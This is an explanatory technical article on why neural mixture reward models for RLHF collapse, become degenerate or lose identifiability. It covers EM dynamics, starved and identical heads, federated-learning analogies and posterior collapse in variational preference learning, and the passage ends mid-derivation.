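# Component collapse and degenerate solutions in neural mixture reward models

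## What is a neural mixture reward model, and what does a failed fit look like?

A neural mixture reward model is a model of human preferences for data in which the annotators, the people who judged a system's outputs, disagree. It assumes that the annotators fall into a few hidden groups, called annotator types, and that everyone of the same type shares one reward function, which scores each response, with higher scores for better ones. A neural network computes each type's reward function with a separate reward head. The heads often share an encoder, the part of the network that turns a prompt and a response into a list of features. Because the annotators' types are unlabeled, training has to infer both the types and the reward functions from the judgments alone, and it can fail badly even while the training loss keeps falling.

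Developers use reward models mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to annotators' judgments, then train a language model or robot controller to produce outputs that score well on it. If the reward model fails to capture something about the annotators, the finished system probably will too.

### One reward function for everybody

Annotators seldom hand out numbers. They see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model connects such picks to rewards. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit it to Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalized it in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ is

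$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction. This matters for mixtures, because two heads can put out quite different scores and still be the same reward function.

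The pooled solution is the single reward function that makes all the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* that where groups disagree, the pooled solution approaches an average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. In their experiment, one group of simulated users wanted answers that an elementary school student could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. With equal numbers from each group, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, below the 50% expected by chance.

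### The mixture likelihood and how EM fits it

A mixture replaces the single function $r$ with $K$ of them, $r_1,\dots,r_K$. Say there are $N$ annotators and annotator $i$ made $m_i$ comparisons, and let $p_k(i,j)$ stand for the Bradley–Terry probability that head $k$ gives to the choice annotator $i$ actually made in comparison $j$. The log-likelihood to maximize is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_k(i,j).$$

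Here $\eta_k$ is the mixture weight of head $k$, the share of the population that the model assigns to it, and the weights sum to one. The product is inside the sum over heads because an annotator keeps one type throughout, so a head has to account for all of that person's choices, including the ones it fits badly.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this likelihood with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. In DPO, the reward of a response is proportional to the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained language model and its probability under the original model. Each head is therefore a whole copy of a language model, but the algebra is the same.

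The logarithm of a sum over heads is awkward to maximize directly. Expectation-maximization (EM), the usual remedy, alternates between two steps. The E-step holds the heads fixed and computes the probability that each annotator belongs to each of them:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_{j} p_k(i,j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \eta_l \prod_{j} p_l(i,j)}.$$

These probabilities are the responsibilities. The M-step holds them fixed and updates everything else:

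$$\eta_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_{ik}, \qquad r_k \leftarrow \arg\max_{r_k} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_{ik} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log p_k(i,j).$$

A head's new mixture weight is its average responsibility, and each head trains on every annotator's comparisons, with annotator $i$'s comparisons weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$. The M-step splits into $K$ separate training jobs if the heads share no parameters, but heads that share an encoder have to train jointly.

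Responsibility quickly concentrates on one head as an annotator makes more comparisons. Suppose two heads have equal mixture weights, and one gives probability 0.6 to each of the annotator's choices while the other gives 0.5. The better head's responsibility is 0.55 after one comparison and 0.97 after twenty, because the ratio of 0.6 to 0.5 is raised to the twentieth power.

Sharing an annotator out among the heads in this way is soft assignment. Hard assignment gives the annotator wholly to the head that fits best. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) writes out the objective behind it, which, apart from a constant factor, is

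$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{k} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log p_k(i,j).$$

The mixture weights no longer appear, and each person counts only through their best head. Chakraborty and colleagues assign users by the same rule. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compute responsibilities, then assign each user to the head with the largest one. Their users mark clips of simulated robots as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. Soft and hard assignment are similar when each annotator has provided many labels. In the example, the soft split is already 97 to 3 after twenty comparisons.

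### What changes when the heads are neural networks

If the reward is linear in fixed features, the M-step is a weighted logistic regression. That problem is convex, so a solver finds the best head for the current assignments wherever it starts, unless some direction separates the labels perfectly. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a linear version of the MaxMin-RLHF algorithm, which starts the heads at random points around the pooled solution and stops when the clusters no longer change. In a linear model like this, earlier iterations affect the next M-step only through the current assignments.

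A neural head gets a limited number of gradient steps in each M-step, which usually leaves it short of its optimum. Chidambaram and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral 7B for one pass through the data per M-step and ran five EM iterations. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) runs both EM steps on each minibatch of 64 comparisons. The next responsibilities therefore depend on how far each head has trained as well as on which annotators it suits. The guarantee that textbook EM never lowers the likelihood between iterations doesn't hold for a few noisy gradient steps, although the loss usually still falls.

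The other change is how much a head can fit. Even a linear head on $d$ features can reproduce any set of labels on $d$ comparisons, provided the feature differences are linearly independent. The final layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of features, while the users simulated by Kim and colleagues gave 50 or 100 labels each. Training the encoder along with the heads raises the limit further. Kim and colleagues instead train theirs on unlabeled robot movements and then freeze it, partly to keep label noise out. A head that matches an annotator's labels perfectly may have memorized them without learning what the annotator likes.

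### One type per annotator, or one per comparison

Some mixtures draw a fresh type for every comparison. The sum over heads then moves inside the sum over comparisons:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x_{ij})\, p_k(i,j).$$

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights $w_k$ depend on the prompt, so one person's choices can fall under one head for a medical question and another for a joke. This version needs no record of who made which comparison, and it makes sense when disagreement depends more on the topic than on the person. However, each responsibility is based on a single label, so in the earlier example the responsibilities stay at 0.55 and 0.45 however many comparisons the person made.

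Results from such models are therefore hard to interpret. Bohne and colleagues trained three heads on a shared GPT-2, a small language model, with preferences that followed sentiment, informativeness or grammar. The average responsibilities began at one third and ended near 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. They describe this as specialization, and the heads did come to differ, with text from the second scoring 0.72 on sentiment and text from the other two scoring 0.62 and 0.63, but the responsibilities had barely moved. If the model had one type per annotator and dozens of comparisons from each, numbers like these would be a warning that the heads had hardly separated. Because it has one type per comparison, the numbers are compatible with either specialization or heads that hardly separated.

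In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) model each ranking of several responses as coming from one type. They ran a synthetic test on the small language model Qwen-3-0.6B. With three or four types, clustering from pairs alone was no better than random guessing, but clustering from longer rankings recovered the groups. They attribute the failure to the limited information in pairs, not to the training.

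| Work | One hidden type governs | Assignment | What one head is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | all of a user's comparisons | hard | a reward model |
| *The Sign Estimator* | all of a user's comparisons | hard | a linear function of fixed features |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | all of an annotator's comparisons | soft | a copy of a language model |
| Kim and colleagues | all of a user's good/bad labels | hard, with a small weight on the other heads | a decoder on a frozen encoder |
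| Shen and colleagues | one comparison | soft, with prompt-dependent weights | a reward function |
| Bohne and colleagues | one comparison | soft | a final layer on a shared GPT-2, or a separate GPT-2 |
| Li and colleagues | one ranking | soft | an adapter on a shared language model |

### An early success, and how easy it was

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues ran the experiment that made neural mixtures look practical. They used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and had GPT-4 simulate the annotators, with an instruction telling each simulated user what to prefer. They set up three pairs of groups: elementary school versus PhD readers, users who wanted concise answers versus users who wanted all the background, and users who liked friendly, funny answers versus users who liked unfriendly ones. For each pair, they trained on 30 users per group and tested on another ten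 per group. The algorithm uses hard assignment, and its inputs include a pretrained reward model for each group. After the fourth iteration, every user was in the right cluster. The paper reports similar results for all three pairs and plots those for reading level.

This is about as favorable a test as one could design. The instructions within a pair are close to opposites, everyone in a group had the same instruction, and the number of heads matched the number of groups. The heads also did not start from scratch. The groups were equal in size for the clustering, although Chakraborty and colleagues skewed them by as much as ten to one when they tested the single reward model. So EM with neural heads can find two types, but the experiment leaves open whether it would find a type that a tenth of the annotators hold, what a third head would do with only two groups to fit, how much noise the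 method tolerates, and whether a different initialization would lead to the same solution.

The results were less clear on harder data. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 training users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each country supplied between 15% and 35% of the users, and each user answered 32 questions. Each country was scored using the head that did best on it. The mixture predicted between 71% and 77% of choices correctly, depending on the country. A single model predicted between 68% and 75%, and was slightly ahead for Indonesia and Mexico. Models trained on the true country labels hardly did better, so there was little accuracy to gain. The mixture produced wider reward gaps between chosen and rejected responses, but at similar accuracy that mostly means the heads' predictions were more confident. Scoring each country by its best head also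 doesn't show whether two countries shared a head.

### Three kinds of failure, by their symptoms

Component collapse occurs when a model fitted with $K$ heads behaves as if it had fewer. In one form, one head's mixture weight approaches one while another's falls to nearly zero. Under hard assignment, the second becomes a starved head, which has no annotators, gets no gradient and stops learning. In the other form, every head stays in use but they have all become the same function. Each annotator's responsibilities then equal the mixture weights, and all the heads rank every pair the same way, even though the mixture weights may look balanced. If only one distinct function is left, the model is equivalent to the pooled solution, with the same disadvantage to minorities, and the loss levels off about where it would with a single reward function. Shen and colleagues add a penalty to their loss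 to stop any one head from dominating, which suggests that they had met the problem or at least expected it.

A memorizing head fits the training data very well. It has only one or a few annotators and gives their recorded choices probabilities close to one, so the total loss drops, sometimes below what the correct grouping would achieve. It does poorly on new comparisons from the same people, perhaps worse than the pooled solution. Memorization is easier to recognize when the labels are noisy. At the lighter of the two noise levels that Kim and colleagues used, 16% of the labels had changed, so a head that matches 99% of such labels must have reproduced nearly all of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues also warn that heads with few users are prone to overfitting and can disrupt the next E-step, so annotators may keep moving between heads late in training.

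The remaining failure can't be detected from a single run, because each run can have a smooth loss curve, plausible mixture weights and nearly the same final loss as the others. It appears only when someone trains the same model again on the same data with a different random seed and compares which annotators are grouped together. Annotators who shared a head in the first run have different heads in the second, and a split that seemed to follow the length of answers now seems to follow their tone. The groups have different members and therefore different reward functions, whereas in label permutation two runs find the same groups under different head numbers and the model is unchanged. Chidambaram and colleagues list sensitivity to initialization among the limitations of their method.

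## Why does one head end up with all the annotators?

A mixture can collapse whether its heads start out identical or far apart. Identical heads get the same EM update, so they stay identical. If the heads start far apart, one may happen to fit every annotator better than the others do. EM then assigns it all the annotators, and the other heads stop learning. Making the initial heads more different helps with the first problem but can cause the second.

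### Identical heads

Suppose all $K$ heads compute the same reward function. They then give annotator $i$'s choices the same probability, which cancels in the formula for the responsibilities and leaves $\gamma_{ik}=\eta_k$ for every annotator. The M-step for head $k$ becomes

$$r_k \leftarrow \arg\max_{r_k}\; \eta_k \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log p_k(i,j).$$

The factor $\eta_k$ doesn't affect where the maximum lies, so every head moves to the pooled solution. The mixture weights don't change, because each new weight is an average of identical responsibilities. EM is then at a fixed point. Heads trained with gradient steps behave the same way if their weights are equal, since each receives the same gradient multiplied by $1/K$.

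The pseudocode of Chidambaram and colleagues starts with $K$ copies of one fine-tuned model and mixture weights of $1/K$. The copies match the original model, so every DPO reward starts at zero, every choice has probability one half, and every responsibility is $1/K$. If followed exactly, the algorithm trains $K$ copies of the pooled solution. No step in the pseudocode makes the copies diverge, so in a real run some incidental difference has to, such as the order in which each copy sees the data. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes a toy problem with two annotators and two copies of a pretrained model, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.0001 added "to break symmetries". The mixture then recovered both annotators' preferences without data on which annotator had made each choice.

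Such a small nudge can be enough because the fixed point is unstable. For a mixture of two Gaussians, *Global analysis of Expectation Maximization for mixtures of two Gaussians* (2016) proves that EM with unlimited data converges either to the two true means, in either order, or to the pooled solution, with both means at their midpoint. EM reaches the pooled solution only if the line between the initial means is exactly perpendicular to the line between the true means, which has probability zero with a random start.

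Still, leaving the neighborhood of the fixed point takes time. Take a case where choices depend on one feature and the two responses in each pair differ by one unit of it. Half the annotators pick the response with more of the feature 60% of the time, and the other half pick it 40% of the time. Two heads give the feature weights of $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. For an annotator with $m$ comparisons, let $S$ be the number of picks for the response with more of the feature minus the number of picks against it. The log-odds between the heads are then exactly $\varepsilon S$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, a full M-step multiplies it by the average of $S^2/m$, which is

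$$1+(m-1)(0.6-0.4)^2.$$

With 20 comparisons per annotator, each iteration multiplies the gap between heads by 1.76, and with 50, by 2.96. A gap of 0.0001 takes roughly 15 iterations to reach the true weight of 0.41 with 20 comparisons, and roughly 8 with 50. Chidambaram and colleagues ran five iterations, which would multiply a gap by only 17 with 20 comparisons per annotator. With a single comparison per annotator, the factor is exactly 1 and the heads never separate, a limit that comes from the data rather than the algorithm.

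Neural heads that take a few gradient steps per M-step will separate more slowly than this, and gradient noise may even push them back together. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) describes a network with two hidden neurons, trained by gradient descent with fresh label noise at every step. The neurons' weights became identical during training, and the pull toward each other got stronger with the learning rate and the noise, up to a threshold. That network wasn't a mixture, but two heads with equal weights can be exchanged without changing the model, just as two neurons can, so the same pull could act on reward heads.

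### The feedback loop behind a starved head

Starting the heads at different random points breaks the tie, but the resulting differences between heads have nothing to do with annotator types. Suppose head A starts out giving nearly the same reward to every response, while head B's random outputs differ by 1 between the two responses in a pair. A gives every choice a probability of about 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood when the logarithms are natural). B gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73 when it happens to be right and 0.27 when it happens to be wrong, for an average loss of 0.81. A is therefore ahead by about 0.12 nats per comparison on a typical annotator of either type, although neither head has learned anything yet.

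From there, training goes as follows:

1. The E-step compares the heads on each annotator's choices. A fits nearly everyone slightly better, so it gets most of the responsibility for nearly everyone.
2. In the M-step, A trains on almost all the comparisons at close to full weight. B trains on the same comparisons with very little weight.
3. A moves toward the pooled solution, which predicts most annotators better than chance. B barely moves.
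4. A's lead is now larger, and the next E-step gives it an even larger share.

Developers of mixture-of-experts networks, in which a router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, ran into this loop years earlier. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the router tends to settle on the same few experts, because the favored ones train faster and the router then selects them more often. The gradient analysis in *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) adds that experts already suited to an input get larger updates, and that running only the top few experts leaves the others with no updates. The analogy is imperfect because a router is itself a trained network, while EM recomputes the responsibilities from how well each head fits. A router also usually handles each input separately, while a mixture with one type per annotator combines the evidence from all of that person's comparisons.

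This adding up makes the loop fast. If one head leads by 0.1 nats on every comparison, the log-odds after $m$ comparisons are $0.1m$:

| Comparisons from the annotator | Odds for the leading head | Its responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.99995 |

So soft assignment soon acts like hard assignment, even in the full EM that Chidambaram and colleagues prefer for its theoretical guarantees. Their opinion-poll experiment has 32 answers per user, so a lead of 0.1 nats per answer gives odds of about 25 to 1. At those odds, soft assignment offers little protection against an early collapse.

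Saturated responsibilities are harmless, and even desirable, when they assign each annotator to the head for that annotator's type, but they do damage when they assign everyone to one head in the first few iterations, before any head has learned a type.

### Shrinking mixture weights

The mixture weights reinforce one head's lead over the other. An annotator's odds are the likelihood ratio between the heads multiplied by the ratio of their mixture weights, and each M-step resets the weights to the average responsibilities. Suppose the weights start equal, head A leads head B by 5 nats on every annotator, and neither head changes. The first E-step gives odds of 148 to 1, so the weights also become 148 to 1. The second E-step multiplies the likelihood ratio by these new weights and gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. By the third, an annotator whose 50 comparisons favored B by 0.1 nats each would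 still go to A, at 148 to 1, whereas hard assignment without mixture weights would give that annotator to B.

A tiny weight slows a head trained by gradient steps, but not one trained with a full M-step. Multiplying all of a head's responsibilities by 0.001 doesn't change which reward function maximizes its objective, so a full M-step moves the head just as far as before. A gradient step shrinks by the same factor. Zhang, Poupart and Trimponias (2019), in *Comparing EM with GD in Mixture Models of Two Components*, analyzed this effect in simple mixtures with unlimited data, starting with one component's weight close to zero. In a mixture of two Gaussians, exact EM multiplies the small weight by a factor greater than one at every iteration, so the component recovers exponentially fast, while gradient descent adds only a small amount per step. In a mixture of two Bernoulli components, where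 each data point is a list of yes-or-no answers, some solutions that use only one component trap gradient descent permanently, although EM escapes from them. In experiments with random starts and more components, EM kept every component in use, while gradient descent often lost some.

This is a bad sign for reward mixtures, because binary choices resemble the Bernoulli case more than the Gaussian one and neural heads train by gradient steps. Optimizers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by its recent typical size, should offset part of the shrinkage as long as the responsibilities are small but not zero. They can't help a head that has no annotators under hard assignment, because its responsibilities are all zero.

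### Starts that guarantee starvation or specialization

Hard assignment has been studied in clustered federated learning. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train shared models without handing over their data. In the clustered version, a server keeps several models, and each client trains only the one with the lowest loss on its own data. If annotators are the clients and heads are the models, this is the same assignment rule as in *The Sign Estimator*. *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (Ghosh, Yin and colleagues, 2020) proves that the IFCA algorithm converges exponentially fast given a good initialization. *The Dynamics of Collapse and Recovery in Clustered Federated Learning* (Sinha and Chatterjee, 2026) describes what happens when the initialization is bad.

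They consider two groups, A and B, and two linear models trained with squared loss. The features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, so apart from a constant for noise, the expected loss of group $g$ under a model with parameters $w$ is

$$L_g(w)=\tfrac12\|w-\theta_g\|^2,$$

where $\theta_g$ is that group's optimum. A model fits a group better simply by being closer to its optimum. If group A makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, the pooled solution is $\bar\theta=\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B$. In each round, a model moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the average optimum of the clients that chose it, and a model that nobody chose stays where it is.

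The specialization theorem covers starts in which

$$\|w_1-\theta_A\|+\|w_2-\theta_B\|<\|\theta_A-\theta_B\|,$$

or the same with the two models exchanged. Group A then picks model 1 in every round, group B picks model 2, and both models converge to their groups' optima. The proof uses the triangle inequality: if model 2 is near $\theta_B$, it must be far from $\theta_A$, and the condition makes it farther from $\theta_A$ than model 1 is. Each update brings both models closer to their own groups, so the condition continues to hold.

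The starvation theorem covers starts in which, for both groups,

$$L_g(w_2)>\max\{L_g(w_1),\,L_g(\bar\theta)\}.$$

Model 2 fits both groups worse than model 1 does, and also worse than the pooled solution $\bar\theta$ would. Both groups therefore pick model 1, which moves in a straight line toward $\bar\theta$. Each group's loss is convex, so along that line it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends, and model 2's loss is higher than both. Neither group ever switches, so model 1 converges to the pooled solution and model 2 never moves.

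A one-dimensional example shows both outcomes. Suppose two groups of equal size have optima at $-1$ and $+1$, so the pooled solution is 0. If the heads start at 0.2 and 3, the first is closer to both optima, with distances of 1.2 and 0.8 against 4 and 2. The pooled solution, at distance 1 from each optimum, is also closer than the second head. The starvation condition therefore holds, and the first head drifts from 0.2 to 0 while the second stays at 3. The average loss falls from 0.52 to 0.50, which looks like ordinary convergence, although a correct fit would bring it to zero. If the heads instead start at $-0.3$ and $0.4$, their distances to the nearer optima are 0.7 and 0.6. The sum, 1.3, is less than the distance of 2 between the optima, so the heads specialize.

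A head that neither group picks in the first round doesn't always starve. With heads at 0.2 and 1.9, both groups again pick the first one, since the group at $+1$ is 0.8 away from it and 0.9 away from the other. But the first head then moves toward 0, and once it passes below 0.1, the group at $+1$ is closer to the head at 1.9 and switches to it. The two heads specialize from then on.

To measure how often random starts lead to each outcome, Sinha and Chatterjee placed both models at random around the midpoint of the two optima, with a spread $\rho$. They drew 20,000 pairs for each value of $\rho$ and simulated 200 rounds. As the spread grew, both groups more often picked the same model at first, more starts met the starvation condition, and more runs stayed collapsed. At the largest spread, each of these happened in over 80% of cases. Every start that met the starvation condition stayed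 collapsed, as the condition guarantees. At smaller spreads, some runs escaped even though both groups had picked the same model at first, as in the example with 0.2 and 1.9.

The spread has this effect because, in many dimensions, a random starting point lies almost at right angles to the line between the two optima, so it is nearly equally far from both. The groups then rank the heads mostly by distance from the center, so they agree. In one dimension, by contrast, a head in the example has to start beyond $-2$ or $2$ to starve. With 1,000 features and optima one unit on either side of the center, a spread well above about 0.045 per feature is enough for the groups to agree most of the time.

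The opposed groups can also stop the active model from updating. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (2023) gives a counterexample in which two clients that belong in different clusters start with the same model, at a point where their gradients cancel. The average update is zero, so no model changes and the wrong clustering is permanent.

### What carries over to neural reward heads

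Under hard assignment, a starved head of any architecture, from a linear function to a whole language model, regains annotators only if some annotator's choices become more probable under it than under the active head. Sinha and Chatterjee found that collapse also persisted in a small neural network trained on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer. Ten clients had normal data, and ten had their 6s and 9s turned upside down with the labels unchanged. One starting model, the pooled model, had been pretrained on everyone's data. The other lay between 45% and 70% of the way from a weak network to one trained on the altered clients. Every client initially picked the pooled model, and in 18 runs of 800 rounds each, the standard routing rule never produced a second usable model. Rules that send clients to idle models sometimes did. Sinha and Chatterjee chose bad starting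 models on purpose, so the experiment is evidence that collapse persists, but not that it is common.

*Motley* (2022), a benchmark of personalized federated learning, provides the best evidence of how common collapse is. With random initialization on EMNIST, another set of handwritten characters, all clients picked the same model after a few rounds. The same happened on the benchmark's other datasets, which include next-word prediction and photographs of landmarks, and training more than two clusters was difficult. Collapse may have been less frequent with simple linear models. None of these tasks involved preferences, but the networks were much closer to neural reward heads than the linear model in the theorems was.

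The guarantees don't carry over to neural heads because they depend on a convex loss, on distance in parameter space, and on each group choosing a head as a block. As a neural head trains toward the pooled solution, it can fit some annotators worse than the idle head does, and those annotators would then switch to the idle head. With Bradley–Terry rewards, the scale of the idle head's outputs also matters. A head that gives every response the same reward has a loss of 0.69 nats on every comparison, so it could draw annotators whom the pooled solution predicts worse than chance, like the minority in the ten-to-one experiment of Chakraborty and colleagues. An idle head with large random outputs has a higher loss and would draw fewer of them.

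When the heads share an encoder, the idle head's own parameters stay fixed, but its input features keep changing to suit the active head, so its predictions change even though it isn't being trained. In the *Motley* experiments, sharing layers between the models made collapse more likely, possibly because the shared layers learned features tied to one cluster. This may be the most important finding for neural reward mixtures, since most of them share an encoder to save memory.

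With three or more heads, collapse can also be partial. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2016) constructs Gaussian mixtures in which randomly initialized EM very probably ends at a bad solution, even with unlimited data. The component centers stay in the region where they started, so several may share one true group while a single center elsewhere covers several groups. The equivalent for reward heads would be two heads that fit the same annotator type and a third that fits a compromise between two other types, even though all three heads have plenty of annotators.

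### The same failure with a continuous annotator variable

Some personalized reward models have no separate heads. Variational preference learning (VPL) describes each user by a vector of numbers, $z$. An encoder reads the user's comparisons and produces a Gaussian distribution over $z$, and a decoder computes the reward of a response given $z$. Training maximizes, for each user $i$ with comparisons $D_i$,

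$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_i)}\Big[\sum_j \log p(\text{choice } j\mid z)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_i)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The second term penalizes distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian. If the encoder returns the standard Gaussian for every user, the penalty is zero, $z$ is pure noise, and the decoder amounts to a single reward function. This is called posterior collapse, and it corresponds to identical heads in a mixture.

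Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for it on two kinds of data. Pets has one prompt and descriptions of four animals, and its two user types disagree only about dogs and cats. UF-P uses many prompts, with choices derived from GPT-4's ratings of the responses. Its users value helpfulness or honesty in the two-type version, and instruction-following or truthfulness as well in the four-type version. To detect collapse, Kim and Kim measured active units, the share of the 1,024 dimensions of $z$ whose average value varies noticeably between users. They compared VPL with a single reward model and with their own method, SPL. With $\beta$ at $3\times10^{-6}$, they obtained:

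| Data | Base model | Single reward, accuracy | VPL, accuracy | VPL, active units | SPL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.5% | 99.7% | not given | 100% |
| Pets | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 75.3% | not given | 100% |
| UF-P, two types | Llama-3.2-3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 88% | 63.3% |
| UF-P, two types | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% |
| UF-P, four types | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% |
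| UF-P, four types | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% |

On four-type UF-P, VPL had no active units at any of the three values of $\beta$ tested, with either base model, and it predicted no better than a single reward model. SPL gained about five points there, so the choices contained information about users that VPL missed. On two-type UF-P, even SPL gained only about one point, so a model lost little by ignoring $z$.

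Simple data evidently doesn't rule out collapse, because VPL can collapse on Pets too. With the smaller Llama model, it separated the two types of pet owner almost perfectly. Kim and Kim tested the encoder further by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with opposite tastes. The encoder's mean for the swapped user had the opposite sign with the smaller model, as one would hope, but with the larger model the mean and variance didn't change at all, which means that VPL had collapsed. Its 75% accuracy with the larger model is hard to reconcile with a completely uninformative $z$, unless the two measurements used different settings.

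Kim and Kim give two reasons for the collapse. Noisy choices and complicated text make it hard for the encoder to produce a stable $z$, so the decoder learns to ignore it. The decoder also receives the full prompt and response, from which it can predict many choices without $z$. Their training curves fit this account, since the encoder's output carried some signal early on and then drifted to the standard Gaussian. The penalty alone can't explain the collapse, because on two-type UF-P the smallest $\beta$ gave zero active units with both base models, while the middle value gave about 90%.

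A high share of active units doesn't guarantee better accuracy. In the two-type runs with about 90% of units active, VPL was still no more accurate than a single reward model, so the encoder distinguished between users in ways that didn't help the decoder. SPL adds a swap loss, which pushes the encoder's means for a user and the swapped user in opposite directions, a more flexible distribution for $z$, and a decoder that can adjust how much it relies on $z$. On four-type UF-P, adding the swap loss alone to VPL with the smaller model raised active units from zero to 46%, but accuracy only from 57.0% to 57.6%. With the larger model, the flexible distribution alone reached 59.1% accuracy, and adding the swap loss raised it to 62.1%. *VISTA* (2026), which infers users' values from a few survey answers, adopts the swap loss for the same reason.

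Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, ran into the problem when they trained VPL across separate clients. Each client had little data, so the penalty outweighed the evidence from its choices. With Qwen-2 0.5B, the frozen base model already had strong preferences between the responses, which left little gradient for $z$. To make the choice depend on $z$, they hid the base model's prediction on a random half of training steps. Their evidence for collapse in plain VPL is mainly plots in which clients who wanted helpfulness overlap with those who wanted harmlessness. Plain VPL still beat the single-reward methods on the clients it had trained on, with a helpfulness win rate of 56% against 46% and 47%. On new clients it fell to 49%, close to the single-reward methods, which suggests that $z$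 had captured something about the training clients that didn't transfer.

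## When can the data not tell a collapsed fit from a correct one?

The collapses described so far are failures of training, where a solution with a higher likelihood exists but EM doesn't reach it. Collapse can also occur when no such solution exists. If the collapsed model and the correct mixture give every possible set of answers the same probability, their likelihoods stay equal however many annotators there are, and better training can't help. A model is identifiable if any two parameter settings that differ by more than a permutation of the labels give different probabilities to at least one set of answers.

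The identifiability of a preference mixture depends mostly on how many choices each annotator makes. When each annotator makes only one, more flexible heads make the mixture harder to identify.

### Opposite tastes that cancel out

Chidambaram and colleagues give a simple counterexample. They assume a linear reward $b^\top\psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ lists the features of a prompt and response and $b$ holds an annotator's weights on them. Half the population has weights $b$, the other half has $-b$, and each person makes one comparison. If $u$ is the difference between the two responses' features, the share of people who pick the first response is

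$$\tfrac12\sigma(b^\top u)+\tfrac12\sigma(-b^\top u)=\tfrac12,$$

because $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$. Every comparison is a coin toss, so one indifferent head, which gives all responses the same reward, fits as well as two heads with weights $b$ and $-b$. Two heads with weights $c$ and $-c$ also fit equally well, for any $c$ at all. Even a run that avoids collapse could therefore end with the wrong types.

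Suppose half the annotators pick the shorter of two answers 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time. In the linear model, these rates correspond to weights of 1.39 and $-1.39$ on brevity if the answers differ in brevity by one unit. With one comparison per annotator, the shorter answer wins half the time, just as it would if nobody cared about length. With two comparisons each, an annotator's picks agree 68% of the time, compared with 50% if nobody cared.

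### When separating two identical heads raises the likelihood

A second-order expansion shows how much this agreement is worth. Start both heads at the pooled solution $r$, with mixture weights of one half, and move them apart to $r+\varepsilon h$ and $r-\varepsilon h$, where $h$ is some function of the prompt and response. For comparison $j$ by annotator $i$, let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the annotator picks the first response and 0 otherwise, let $p_{ij}$ be the pooled solution's probability that $y_{ij}=1$, and let $h_{ij}$ be the difference in $h$ between the two responses. To second order, the log-likelihood of the annotator's choices changes by $\varepsilon S_i-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2C_i$ under one head and by $-\varepsilon S_i-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2C_i$ under the other, where

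$$S_i=\sum_{j}(y_{ij}-p_{ij})\,h_{ij},\qquad C_i=\sum_{j}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,h_{ij}^2.$$

The summed score $S_i$ is positive if the annotator favors responses with high $h$ more than the pooled solution predicts. $C_i$ is the curvature of the loss, the price of moving a head away from the pooled solution in either direction. Averaging the two likelihoods and taking the logarithm cancels the first-order terms and leaves a total change of

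$$\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\sum_i\big(S_i^2-C_i\big).$$

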